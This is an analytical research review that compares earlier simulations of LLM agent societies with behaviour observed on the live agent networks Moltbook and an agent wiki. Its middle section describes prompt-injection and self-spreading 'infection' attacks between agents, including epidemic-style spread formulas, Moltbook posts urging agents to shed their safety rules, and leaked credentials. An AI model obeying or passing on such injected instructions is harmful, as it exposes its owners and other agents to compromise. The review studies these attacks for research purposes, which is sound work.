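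Wording is better evidence of copying, especially for coined terms. An agent whose page showed only #4 wrote R4 just 5% of the time, and it's hard to see how the question itself could have determined this. The researchers acknowledge that the record shows what agents could have read, not what they did read.

Other websites might help show where the names came from. In Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a German researcher describes searching for the agents elsewhere by their odd names and repeated phrases. A group of volunteers says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, though much of this is unconfirmed. If agents that couldn't have seen the wiki used the same names on other sites, the names would likely have come from the model itself.

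Agents on the wiki clearly did some copying, and this counts as foreseen. Both laboratory studies had reported in 2024 that agents adopt each other's arbitrary choices, as a finding about agents, not people. Someone guessing from Reddit would have predicted shared slang, but probably not that newcomers would build their usernames from the same few pieces, since people usually want a name of their own.

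### Why the wiki became a patchwork

The laboratory groups usually either settled on one option or stayed divided throughout. On the wiki, conventions tended to differ from page to page. Two messages on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to use the same form than two messages on different pages, compared with 15 points in the simulation.

The naming game paired agents at random from the whole group, so a successful name could spread to everyone. On the wiki, agents mostly copied the page in front of them, so different conventions could persist on different pages. Ashery and colleagues had warned that a more realistic network might change the results profoundly, but they didn't predict how.

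The strength of copying also differed. *β* is the slope of the laboratory curve when a group is evenly split, so it can be compared with the slopes measured on the wiki. Groups in the laboratory needed a slope above 1 to turn a small lead into a large one. The slopes for wording on the wiki were between 0.79 and 0.94. At those values, agents roughly preserve the mix of forms they find and slowly add their own habits to it. The true slopes may be somewhat higher, because any mistake about what an agent had read would make its choices look less dependent on the page.

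This result would surprise anyone who extrapolated from the 2024 study, in which better models followed majorities more strongly. OpenAI's agents in 2026 presumably ran on much better models than GPT-4 Turbo, so by that pattern they should have converged quickly. But they also had a test to complete and full pages to read, not just a list of opinions. The later song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, in which more capable models generally herded less, would have been a better guide.

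The patchwork counts as missed, though the way the researchers chose their 17 conventions probably exaggerates it. They began with 32 and kept only those that agents used often enough and in which the less common form made up at least 5% of uses. The second requirement would have excluded any convention on which nearly all agents agreed, so we don't know how many habits the whole wiki shared. The importance of recent visibility also counts as missed, because the 2023 network simulation found that newcomers favored agents with many accumulated links, and neither 2024 study included a feed.

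Nobody has planted a term on the wiki to test whether a committed minority could overturn a convention there. De Marzo and colleagues argue that such agents are easy to steer because whoever writes first sets the pattern for later arrivals. Their rule implies gradual change instead of a tipping point. With floors of 0.05 and 0.04, form A would eventually make up about 56% of a page, or about 80% if a tenth of the writers always used it. But most pages were active for only about an hour, so the first few messages would often matter more than these long-run shares.

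### Cooperation that nobody requested

The agents on the wiki copied each other's wording and also left answers that other agents could use, although nobody had asked them to help each other. An agent could benefit from reading the wiki, but it probably gained nothing from its own posts.

Unrequested cooperation on this scale counts as missed. Neither of the 2024 studies predicted it. In the naming game, agents earned points for matching, so their agreement wasn't unrequested help. Ashery and colleagues even report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score. The agents in the majority experiment received no reward, but joining a majority doesn't help anyone. Smallville came slightly closer when Maria agreed to help Isabella with the party, though the researchers had planted the plan and Isabella asked her in person.

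Copying may explain how the cooperation continued, since an agent that opens a page full of answers may follow the example and add its own. But copying can't explain why the first agents posted answers when there was nothing to copy. They may have done so because they were trained to be helpful, or because they shared a difficult task.

The cooperation was also fairly limited. The agents never built a list of the wiki's pages, which would have helped every newcomer. At the end, 3,769 pages had only 1,022 links between them, and 88% of the pages had no links from other pages. The agents relied almost entirely on the wiki's own feed to find pages, although De Marzo and colleagues write that the agents "organised themselves".

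People who forecast AI's behavior were also surprised. Thomas Larsen, who helped write both the first report on the wiki and the forecast *AI 2027*, told Axios that he and his co-authors hadn't expected such obviously misaligned behavior "this soon".

### Languages proposed on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook proposed their own languages, which alarmed some observers in the site's first week. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares the reaction with an earlier scare about bots that had supposedly built a secret language. Some news reports also said the agents had asked for an encrypted channel where humans couldn't follow their conversations.

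A proposal becomes a convention only if other agents use it. In January 2026, one agent published a language called Moltspeak v0.1, but Lewis notes that version 0.2 never appeared. Another agent, void watcher, coined the pronoun *rek~mi* for an "I" that an agent reconstructs from a summary of its earlier self. Evidence of adoption would be several agents with different owners using either one in ordinary messages, not just discussing it. So far there is no such evidence for any of the proposed languages. Lewis's data covers only Moltbook's first twelve days, so agents could have adopted one later, but a language in regular use would probably have attracted attention by now.

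The naming game suggests why such a language might fail. Its agents changed their choice when they failed to match their partner and lost points. On Moltbook, agents can already understand each other in English, and an agent that switches to Moltspeak risks getting no answer. The wiki's coined terms were much easier for a newcomer to adopt, since it could read R4 on a page and use it in the next message without learning anything else.

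## Malicious instructions, token promotion and spam

Agents that copy each other's spelling might also copy malicious instructions, and two papers simulated this. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) spread a harmful image among as many as a million agents, and *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) spread a harmful text through a small town of agents that used Smallville's memory system. In both simulations, the attacker only has to reach one agent, which follows the instruction and passes it on. These claims are about agents rather than people, so they can count as foresight.

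### Two simulated infections

Gu and colleagues' agents could look at images, and each kept an album of the ones it had seen recently. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and sent it to its partner with a question about it. The partner saved the image and answered the question. The planted image made agents produce a harmful sentence the researchers had chosen beforehand, and any agent with the image in its album could pass it on.

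The researchers described the spread with the kind of model that epidemiologists use. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. A carrier that asks a question infects a healthy partner with probability *β*, and any carrier recovers during a round with probability *γ*. Then

change in *c* per round = ½*βc*(1 − *c*) − *γc*

The ½ is there because an agent asks the question only half the time. If *β* is more than twice *γ*, the infection grows until the share of carriers reaches 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. With *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1, for example, the share levels off at 75%. If *β* is twice *γ* or less, the infection dies out no matter how many agents carry it at first.

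A growing infection spreads fast because the time it needs rises only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every attempt succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

In the largest run, nearly all of the million agents produced the harmful sentence within 27 to 31 rounds. The researchers started that run with 1,024 carriers to save computing costs, although a caption in the paper mentions only one. By their formula, starting with one carrier would have taken at least 14 more rounds. In runs with 256 agents, a single carrier was enough to start the spread.

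The simulation's assumptions make it easier for the infection to spread. Every agent meets a new partner in every round and always accepts the image. All the agents run on one or two models, and the researchers designed the image for those models. Carriers recover only when newer images push the harmful one out of the album. In one test with 256 agents, shrinking the album from ten images to two cut the share of agents that produced the harmful sentence in round 16 from 89% to 56%. A harmful text, which would be more like a Moltbook post, infected no agents.

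Lee and Tiwari got an instruction to spread through a simulated town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, it reached everyone in about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. Because the number of turns grew more slowly than the number of agents, Lee and Tiwari infer that infections spread more efficiently in larger populations. But this pattern occurs whenever each new carrier can infect others, and Gu and colleagues' formula also implies it.

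The infection also depended on the town's memory system. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, and GPT-4o rated the importance of the planted text at 1.9 out of 10, about the same as cleaning a room in Smallville. At that rating, the infection died out after about three turns, and it took over the town only when the researchers manipulated the rating.

In a separate test with agents that worked on documents together, GPT-4o ignored harmful text more often than the older GPT-3.5, but carried out the instruction more reliably when it didn't ignore the text. Lee and Tiwari conclude that stronger models aren't necessarily safer.

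In another experiment from 2024, a worm called Morris-II spread an instruction between email assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment showed such a worm was feasible, not that one had spread through public email.

### Attacks posted on Moltbook

Zhang and colleagues searched the posts and comments from Moltbook's first nine days for wording typical of seven kinds of attack and found 15,915 matches. *Prompt injection*, meaning text written so that an agent mistakes it for an instruction it should follow, made up 3.7%. Social engineering, which relies on persuasion, made up 31.9%, and the best-known examples urged agents to free themselves from their safety rules. The largest category, API injection, made up 61.5%, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain what wording they counted, and harmless technical posts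 could easily match on a site where agents discuss software.

Identifying attacks by their wording is unreliable because it may flag a post that quotes an attack to warn others and will miss an attack phrased in unusual words. One of the paper's examples of prompt injection is closer to a bug report, since it describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system.

*When Agents Talk* has better evidence. It used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the first 17 days and classified 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were only manipulative, using flattery or appeals to fear, for example, and human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this label. The model classified 1.48% of all posts as malicious, which covers scams, attempts to steal passwords and commands that could damage a computer. A security expert reviewed these posts, so this figure is probably the best estimate of how common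 real attacks were.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports an almost identical figure of 18.4% for risky instructions, but the match is a coincidence. Its figure covers any post containing words such as "run", "must" or "how to", so harmless instructions such as a recipe would also count.

Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts drew six times the engagement of normal posts, measured by average score (309.3 compared with 51.3). Attack posts got only about twice as many comments (8.0 compared with 3.8).

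Even the difference in scores may come from a couple of posts. The average score of all posts was about 62, which implies that the search flagged about 5,600 posts with a combined score of about 1.7 million. The four highest-scoring posts in the data, which the paper describes as social engineering, total 2.8 million points, so the search can't have flagged all four. If it flagged two of them, the other flagged posts averaged at most about 80 points, not far above normal posts.

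High scores also don't show that agents liked these posts, since each of the four has more than 20 points for every agent in the data. Three of the four authors were among the site's busiest commenters, with more than 19,000 comments each in nine days. They were probably running scripts and may have automated votes too.

### Warnings and obedience

Some agents warned others. Manik and Wang found that comments with words such as "unsafe" or "risky" were more common under posts that contained instructions. But posts about computer security tend to contain commands and attract comments about risk, so the topic may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues classified 7.5% of the replies to attack posts as defensive and 4.9% as compliant. In another 17.0%, agents discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical question.

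A warning rate of 7.5% is notable on a site where agents almost never disagree with each other. *When Agents Talk* found that malicious skills and untrustworthy code were the third most common topic among posts with more than 50 comments. In the 2024 simulations, by contrast, healthy agents couldn't tell each other about the infection. It is unknown whether the warnings on the site protected anyone.

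None of these studies shows that an agent obeyed an attack. An agent can agree to a request in a reply without carrying it out. Manik and Wang say they don't know whether any agent followed the instructions they counted.

Leaked passwords are slightly more suggestive. *The Moltbook Files* reports that agents publicly posted passwords, access keys and the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like access keys, from 101 agents. Some may be fakes or examples, and nobody has checked how many were posted after another agent asked for them.

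The only live test comes from *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by Zenity Labs, a security company's research group. Zenity Labs published posts containing a harmless link and, in less than a week, logged visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. In preliminary tests, its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, mostly ignored simple prompt injections.

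A stranger's post can influence what many agents do next. But an agent that normally opens links in interesting posts might still refuse to send someone a password. Some of the internet addresses that opened the link may also have belonged to people or to programs archiving the site. I would say Lee and Tiwari partly foresaw agents' obedience to other agents' text, because the live evidence covers only a harmless request.

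Moltbook's database, which held the keys to every agent's account, was exposed for a few days, so an attacker could have reached agents without persuading any of them. According to Fortune (2026), the database also held over 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, a few of which included keys to other services such as OpenAI's. People had set up the site incorrectly, so no simulation of agents' behavior could have predicted the exposure.

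### Tokens

In Smallville, Project Sid and OASIS, no agent had an owner who could make money from it. On Moltbook, making money was the most common reason to post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first 61 days were token operations, including 96% of posts on 9 February, the busiest day.

Most of these posts used mbc-20, a format that outside developers had adapted from a similar one for Bitcoin. An agent posts a line of code claiming some amount of a token. A program on another website reads the post and credits the agent, and an owner who has linked a cryptocurrency wallet can then collect the tokens. At least 29 tokens used this format. The process works even if no person or other agent reads the posts, and Moltbook serves only as a public record.

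Only 6,362 agents, less than 4% of those that posted, both minted tokens and talked. Just 8.2% of token posts got a comment, compared with 61.3% of other posts, so much of the apparent silence on Moltbook comes from token posts, which didn't need a reply. Even without the token posts, however, the paper puts reciprocity at only 2.7%.

Many of the minting accounts probably had the same owners. Zhang and colleagues found one line of minting code 2,411 times under 136 names. They also report that 13.7% of all agents showed signs of coordination, but this figure is less reliable because it includes agents that commented on their own posts, which is normal for an author.

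The simulations did not predict token promotion. Anyone who used social media in 2024 would have expected some cryptocurrency spam on Moltbook, but probably not that it would make up most of the posts.

### Flooded threads

Spam affected comments even more than posts. In the October 2026 data, bots flooded 0.8% of posts, and those posts hold about half of all stored comments, or roughly 300 each. De Marzo and colleagues counted a thread as flooded if fewer than half of its comments had unique text or if it had fewer than one distinct author per five comments. Many of these threads had suspiciously regular totals, such as 505 or 1,005 comments. Any average of comments per post on Moltbook therefore depends heavily on whether researchers removed these threads.

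Some of the repetition may not be malicious. Zenity Labs noticed that the same posts stayed at the top of the site's popularity ranking for more than two weeks. An agent that fetches this ranking at every heartbeat will keep seeing the same posts, and if it doesn't remember its earlier visits, it may comment each time. A second upvote, however, cancels the first, which could help explain why upvotes on Moltbook lag behind comments in large threads.

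The busiest accounts can't have been ordinary agents on a half-hourly heartbeat. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one account wrote 31,740 comments in nine days, which would be more than 70 per heartbeat. *When Agents Talk* also identified two spam campaigns that produced about 5,000 posts in one minute at their peak.

The simulations also did not predict spam, which their designs ruled out. OASIS limited how often agents were active, and the 2023 network simulation gave every newcomer the same number of links, so no agent in either could flood the network. The agents also had no reason to send spam.

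### Did an infection spread on Moltbook?

No study reports a self-spreading instruction on Moltbook. If one had spread widely through public posts, the share of attacks should have risen as more agents picked it up, and the attacks should have come from a growing number of accounts. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the share instead peaked at 20% on the second day, when the site had very few agents, and soon settled at about 4%. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, a single actor was behind most of the prompt injection that researchers observed.

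Most of the more than 100,000 agents that made token posts seem to have joined in order to mint tokens. On the busiest day, 73,750 agents posted for the first time. The token posts resemble an infection because so many agents made them and many were nearly identical, but an infection would have converted agents that were already talking. Only about 2,600 agents went from conversation to tokens, and their owners may have told them to.

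An infection would also spread differently on Moltbook than in the simulations, where an agent could infect only one partner at a time. A post on Moltbook can have hundreds of readers, and the infection would grow if, on average, more than one reader of each post published a working copy. With 500 readers per post, that requires more than one reader in 500 to do so. Attackers did post instructions and no outbreak followed, so the share of readers who published working copies was probably very low.

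The models' resistance to simple injections may be one reason. Moltbook also suspended accounts that posted the same text twice, which would stop an instruction that copies itself word for word. Spam may even have helped, because Zenity Labs found that it pushed new posts out of view within minutes, so an agent that checked the site every half hour would miss most of them.

An infection could also have spread out of sight, through private messages, skills or files on owners' computers. Zenity Labs saw other agents republish variations of its posts, which is a little like an infection. But Zenity Labs gives only a few examples, and an agent can imitate a post without following any instruction in it.

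Later laboratory work suggests that such an infection is technically possible. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a single message infected a chain of three agents in a closed test. Heartbeats triggered each step, with no human involved. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found instructions in its own testing that copied themselves between simulated agents. It saw no effects outside the simulation, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026).

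Moltbook therefore probably had no large public infection, at least in its first weeks, but researchers had no way to detect a small or private one. The 2024 prediction is untested because it depends on how often agents pass an instruction on and how quickly they lose it, and nobody has measured either on Moltbook. Researchers could use the public dataset to make a first estimate of how often agents pass instructions on, by counting how many agents that commented on a post containing a malicious instruction later posted the same instruction.

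## Why the simulations matched some patterns and missed others

The simulations had no spam or token promotion because researchers chose who took part, but this doesn't explain why the simulations also missed how rare downvotes were. Other possible reasons include what the agents saw and remembered, how researchers judged the results, and how much the models have changed since 2023.

### What the agents saw

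If agents copy what they see, a simulation should do best when it shows them the same things the live network does. This fits the 2024 laboratory experiments, in which agents saw and copied each other's choices, as they later did on the wiki. It also fits the 2023 network simulation, which gave agents link totals instead of a feed and missed the importance of recent activity.

Downvotes fit this explanation too, since OASIS showed agents a dislike option and Moltbook's early checklist had no voting step. The sample posts in Moltbook's instructions may also have influenced where agents posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the site's instruction files, and every sample post in them went to the general submolt, as did 63.4% of real posts. But every new agent also joins that submolt by default, so copying the samples is only one possible explanation for that share.

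Extreme popularity is harder to explain in this way. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of simulated societies, reran the 2023 network simulation both with link counts visible and in a new version where agents saw no counts and chose friends after talking to them one at a time. The power-law exponent was 2.13 in the new version and 1.90 when agents saw the counts, a difference within the margin of error. With only 300 agents, many distributions would look like a power law. Still, a few agents became very popular even when none could see link counts.

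The explanation therefore works best for conventions and votes. Researchers could test it for votes by giving OASIS's agents Moltbook's checklist instead of the menu of actions. If dislikes nearly disappeared, the menu was probably why OASIS had so many.

### Memory on Moltbook

Smallville's agents could recall earlier conversations, which may be why they seemed to form relationships and Moltbook's agents mostly didn't. But researchers disagree about which agents had memory. Li and colleagues are wrong to say that Smallville's agents had none, because the memory stream was the core of the agents' scaffold. They also write that Moltbook's agents had memory, which Zerhoudi and colleagues deny. Who is right about Moltbook depends on how OpenClaw stores information.

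OpenClaw keeps memories as text files on the owner's computer. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), dated two weeks before Moltbook opened, describes two kinds. One is a daily log, and the agent reads today's and yesterday's entries when a session starts. The other is an optional file of long-term facts, which loads only in the agent's main, private session. Heartbeats already ran in the main session by then, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). An agent with default settings could therefore draw on both its files and its recent conversation when it visited Moltbook.

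On 14 March, five days after Zerhoudi and colleagues' data ends, a programmer added the option to start each heartbeat in a fresh session (OpenClaw, *Generated Docs Artifacts*, 2026). This option reduces the text the model processes at each heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens (word pieces) to between 2,000 and 5,000, so many owners may have switched to it since then. Some agents could have lacked their history even earlier, because owners could already schedule visits as separate jobs.

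Zerhoudi and colleagues were therefore wrong about the default software, but Moltbook's agents may still have remembered very little. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the model remembers only what it or the software saves to disk, and that the default heartbeat prompt does no memory maintenance. Before condensing a long conversation, the software tells the agent to save important information. However, heartbeats don't stop a session from expiring, so an agent whose owner rarely writes to it can lose the conversation and keep only its files.

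Smallville's scaffold automatically stored every encounter and looked up the relevant ones before the agent spoke. An agent on Moltbook has to decide to make a note about another agent. The instruction that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote is to record the time of the agent's last visit, with no mention of whom it met.

This difference could explain why Moltbook's agents formed so few lasting ties. But groups can keep habits that none of their members remember, as the wiki's agents did. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a similar effect in laboratory groups of agents that also had no memory. They added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 and later removed them. On a question about how to classify gender, the group kept the stubborn agents' opinion after they had gone. On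 a question about energy sources, the group returned to its earlier opinion even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders generally don't know a Moltbook agent's model, prompt or memory system, so they can't compare agents with and without memory. Owners could do this by starting two sets of identical agents, switching on fresh sessions for one set, and counting how often each set returned to agents it had already met.

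### Goals and characters

Sandbox researchers also gave their agents goals and personalities, which can produce the behavior that a study reports. The PIMMUR audit included an experiment from a 2024 study of false news. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, as humans often do. With that instruction, 56% of agents came to believe the false story, compared with 33% without it. Many of the agents without it said they wanted independent verification first.

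Goals may also help explain why agents cooperated in Smallville and on the wiki but rarely on Moltbook, which gave them no shared task. But agents showed some behavior, such as excessive agreeableness, without being assigned a goal.

Agents' characters seem to have had little effect on where they posted on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile, though that figure exaggerates the mismatch because an agent that posts only in the general submolt can't match its profile. In a sandbox, the scaffold usually puts the character description in the prompt for every decision, whereas a Moltbook profile may be a line the agent wrote once, when it registered.

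### Owners, money, attackers and departures

The sandboxes had no spam or token promotion because they were closed to outsiders. Moltbook's other differences from the simulations mostly remain when researchers remove outsiders' posts from the data, which suggests that outsiders didn't cause most of them. Reciprocity stays low without token posts, and De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes lag behind comments even after excluding flooded threads. The wiki's agents had nothing to sell, and they still cooperated in ways that no simulation had predicted.

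Departures may matter more for relationships. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite research in which Reddit communities kept 50 to 60% of new users beyond the first week, while Moltbook lost most of its agents. If a fifth of today's active agents were still active in a month, and agents left independently, only 4% of pairs would still have both members. Smallville's residents couldn't leave, so every acquaintance lasted until the simulation ended. Researchers could easily rerun the simulation with agents leaving at Moltbook's rate.

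But departures can't explain why most comments never get an answer, since the replies that do come usually arrive long before most agents leave.

### Comparing agents with people

Researchers who want to simulate people have good reason to treat it as a mistake when agents behave unlike people. This may be why they didn't use the agreeableness in Smallville, the short repost chains in OASIS or the dislikes on Chirper.ai to predict how agents would behave.

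This explanation doesn't cover every miss. OASIS reported a difference in how agents and people use dislikes, but it was the opposite of the one on Moltbook. Looking for differences would not have been enough unless the simulator had also matched the site more closely.

A comparison with people can also mislead when it uses only group totals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Two neighbors earned 7 points each if both cooperated and nothing if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 10. In each round, players learned what their neighbors had done and chose again.

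The researchers tried nine models, which cooperated at very different rates. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. On a regular grid, people cooperated 37% of the time and Llama 4's agents 29%. Cooperation fell at first in both groups and then leveled off.

The agents' average cooperation rate was similar to people's, but individual agents were much less like individual people. Cooperation rates varied far less among agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points, and agents responded differently to what their neighbors had done. The averages were similar partly because the researchers had picked the best match out of nine.

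A group's overall rate gives little information about its individual members. A 37% cooperation rate could mean that every member cooperates 37% of the time, or that 37% of members always cooperate and the rest never do.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) call for a "sociology of machines" in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. It would study agents as social actors without assuming that theories about people apply to them. Forecasters who took this approach would report every clear difference between agents and people as a possible fact about agents, along with the conditions under which it appeared.

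### Newer models

Smallville ran on GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by the time Moltbook opened. Rerunning an old simulation with a newer model and changing nothing else would be the cleanest way to measure the model's effect, but nobody seems to have done this with Smallville or OASIS.

The study with the stubborn agents comes fairly close for majority-following. It used much the same procedure as the 2024 experiment, but with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on real issues in place of meaningless letters. The same S-shaped curve fitted the results once De Marzo and colleagues added a term, *h*, for the model's own preference:

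*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Suppose 80% of a group holds the second opinion, so the first opinion's lead (*m*) is −0.6, and the strength of majority-following (*β*) is 2. If agents slightly prefer the first opinion (*h* = 0.2), each one chooses it 17% of the time. That is less than its current 20% share, so the majority grows despite the agents' preference. With a stronger preference (*h* = 0.4), they choose the first opinion 31% of the time, and the majority shrinks.

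Groups running on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, could get stuck on the opinion they would otherwise reject for more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. Agents therefore still follow majorities, but how strongly depends on the model and the question. The song experiment, which covered 13 models, also suggests this. Changes in models probably explain differences in the size of an effect better than they explain patterns that the simulations missed altogether.

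Newer models create another problem because they often recognize the experiment they are in. For the PIMMUR audit, six recent models read the instructions from published simulations and tried to name what each was testing. They succeeded 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot. The pilot covered only 39 papers and the full audit 350, so the different mix of studies may explain some of the increase.

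Agents can behave differently when they recognize an experiment. One of the audited studies tested social balance theory, which predicts, for example, that the enemy of my enemy becomes my friend. When the prompt spelled out who liked whom, 60.7% of groups ended up balanced, compared with 34.4% when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. Some agents given the explicit prompt cited the theory in their reasoning. Agents on a public website have no experiment to recognize, so classic laboratory tests could become less useful for predicting behavior on live networks as models improve.

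The model's effect is also hard to separate from that of its surroundings. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to do so by calling behavior "instruction-driven" if it changed along with Moltbook's files and "model-driven" if it didn't. But behavior that stayed the same through the six changes they studied might still respond to a different one. Ferrarotti and colleagues compare the problem to an old debate in psychology over whether personality or circumstances determine what people do, and argue that researchers should study how the two combine. An agent enters a situation with habits from training, and what it reads there affects its behavior only while that text is in its context.

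### A common source in human text

A competing explanation is that simulations and live networks agree because both use models trained on human forums. If so, we would learn nothing from a simulation that we couldn't learn by reading Reddit.

This objection is serious for matches that also hold for people, such as abuse that attracts more abuse, but weaker where agents differ from people. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, soon after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. They used embeddings of post titles to measure how varied each community was, how much communities differed from one another, and how well each community's posts fitted its name.

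Reddit's communities were more varied internally than Moltbook's, more distinct from one another, and closer to the topics their names suggest. Moltbook's communities drifted further from those topics over time. Repetitive token posts may explain part of this, but Moltbook's shallow threads, missing downvotes and slow growth of upvotes are also unlike Reddit. Training on forum text can't by itself explain why agents behave differently from forum users.

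The models in the simulations and the live networks also had similar training after pretraining, which may be why agents were too agreeable in both Smallville and Moltbook. The match still has some value, because reading Reddit would not have revealed this agreeableness.

Some similarities may need neither explanation. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that universal mechanisms make attention fade in similar ways among people and agents. Any feed that keeps adding posts pushes old ones out of sight, whether its readers are people or agents.

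Models trained only on historical text could help separate these accounts, because they have never read an internet forum. The PIMMUR paper mentions three, Talkie-13B, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM-7B, as a way to avoid agents that recognize modern experiments. If such models produced the same patterns in a simulated Reddit, forum text could not be the cause. If the patterns disappeared, the small models might have failed at the task, so the experiment would also need a modern model of similar size that had read forums.

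Correctly predicting the effect of a change would be stronger evidence of foresight. Suppose a simulation predicted that agents would hold deeper conversations after a website added a reply step to their instructions. If they did, their training text alone could not explain the difference, because the models and their training text would be the same before and after the change.

### What a simulation has to show

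PIMMUR stands for six requirements for simulations of human society. The researchers checked 576 studies against them. The percentages leave out studies that didn't report enough information to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, values or personalities | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures invented by researchers | 92.6% |
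| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Most models can't identify the experiment from its instructions | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria. The figure for minimal control is uncertain because language models judged the prompts and agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The models sometimes counted an ordinary personality description as steering.

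The PIMMUR paper says its principles don't apply to studies that ask how groups of machines behave, and some of them would be poor rules for predicting agent networks. The 2024 majority experiment, for example, would fail the principles on profile and memory, and its simplicity made it less like human society, but also more like the wiki.

The audit's herding experiment raises the same issue. In the original design, agents saw a count of other agents' answers, and the odds that they changed their own were about 1.5 times as high as when they had to learn those answers through discussion. The PIMMUR researchers therefore consider the original herding largely an artifact, which is reasonable if the question is how people behave in conversation. But Moltbook shows agents vote counts, so the original design may be the better guide to behavior there.

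Minimal control matters in either case, because a result that depends on an instruction will carry over only to agents given a similar instruction. The other principles need adapting. Simulated agents should see, remember and know roughly the same things as agents on the live network, and researchers should compare the results with data from live agents where it exists.

A result should also survive small changes to the simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told agents to be strategic and maximize their payoff, and wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change affected another model's rate by only 1 point.

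On Moltbook, thousands of owners describe their agents in whatever format they like and run them on different models. A sandbox result that depends on bullet points is unlikely to hold across such a mixture. Ye and colleagues recommend varying the agents, their interactions and the wider system, and applying stricter checks as the claims become more ambitious. A simulation that suggests ideas needs only modest checks, but one meant to explain a cause or guide policy needs many more. A forecast about an open network needs checks near the strict end of that range. By this standard, the song experiment supports a forecast of herding much better than Smallville's single two-day run supports a forecast of friendship.

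Controlled studies are still needed despite these criticisms. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that they let researchers change an agent's prompt, replay an interaction and estimate what would have happened otherwise. In the naming game, for example, researchers tested agents alone and in groups, which showed that the preference for M came from interaction. They could not have learned this just from finding M everywhere on a live network.

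Moltbook's changing instructions show how hard it is to identify causes by observation. On 14 February, the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the general submolt. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the submolt's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so all other posts fell by 79%. The new rule therefore probably didn't cause most of the decline.

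After a limit on new agents' activity was introduced on 8 February, the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. Again, the limit may not explain the whole drop. Token posts peaked on 9 February, so many of the newcomers had probably come to mint tokens and would have written few comments anyway.

Moltbook's operators could run a controlled experiment, because agents download their checklist from the site's server. The server could send a randomly chosen half of the agents a version with a step for answering replies, and the other half a version without it. The two halves would still read each other's posts, which might make the difference between them harder to detect. If researchers simulated both versions and published their predictions beforehand, the experiment would also test whether the simulations predicted the effect correctly.
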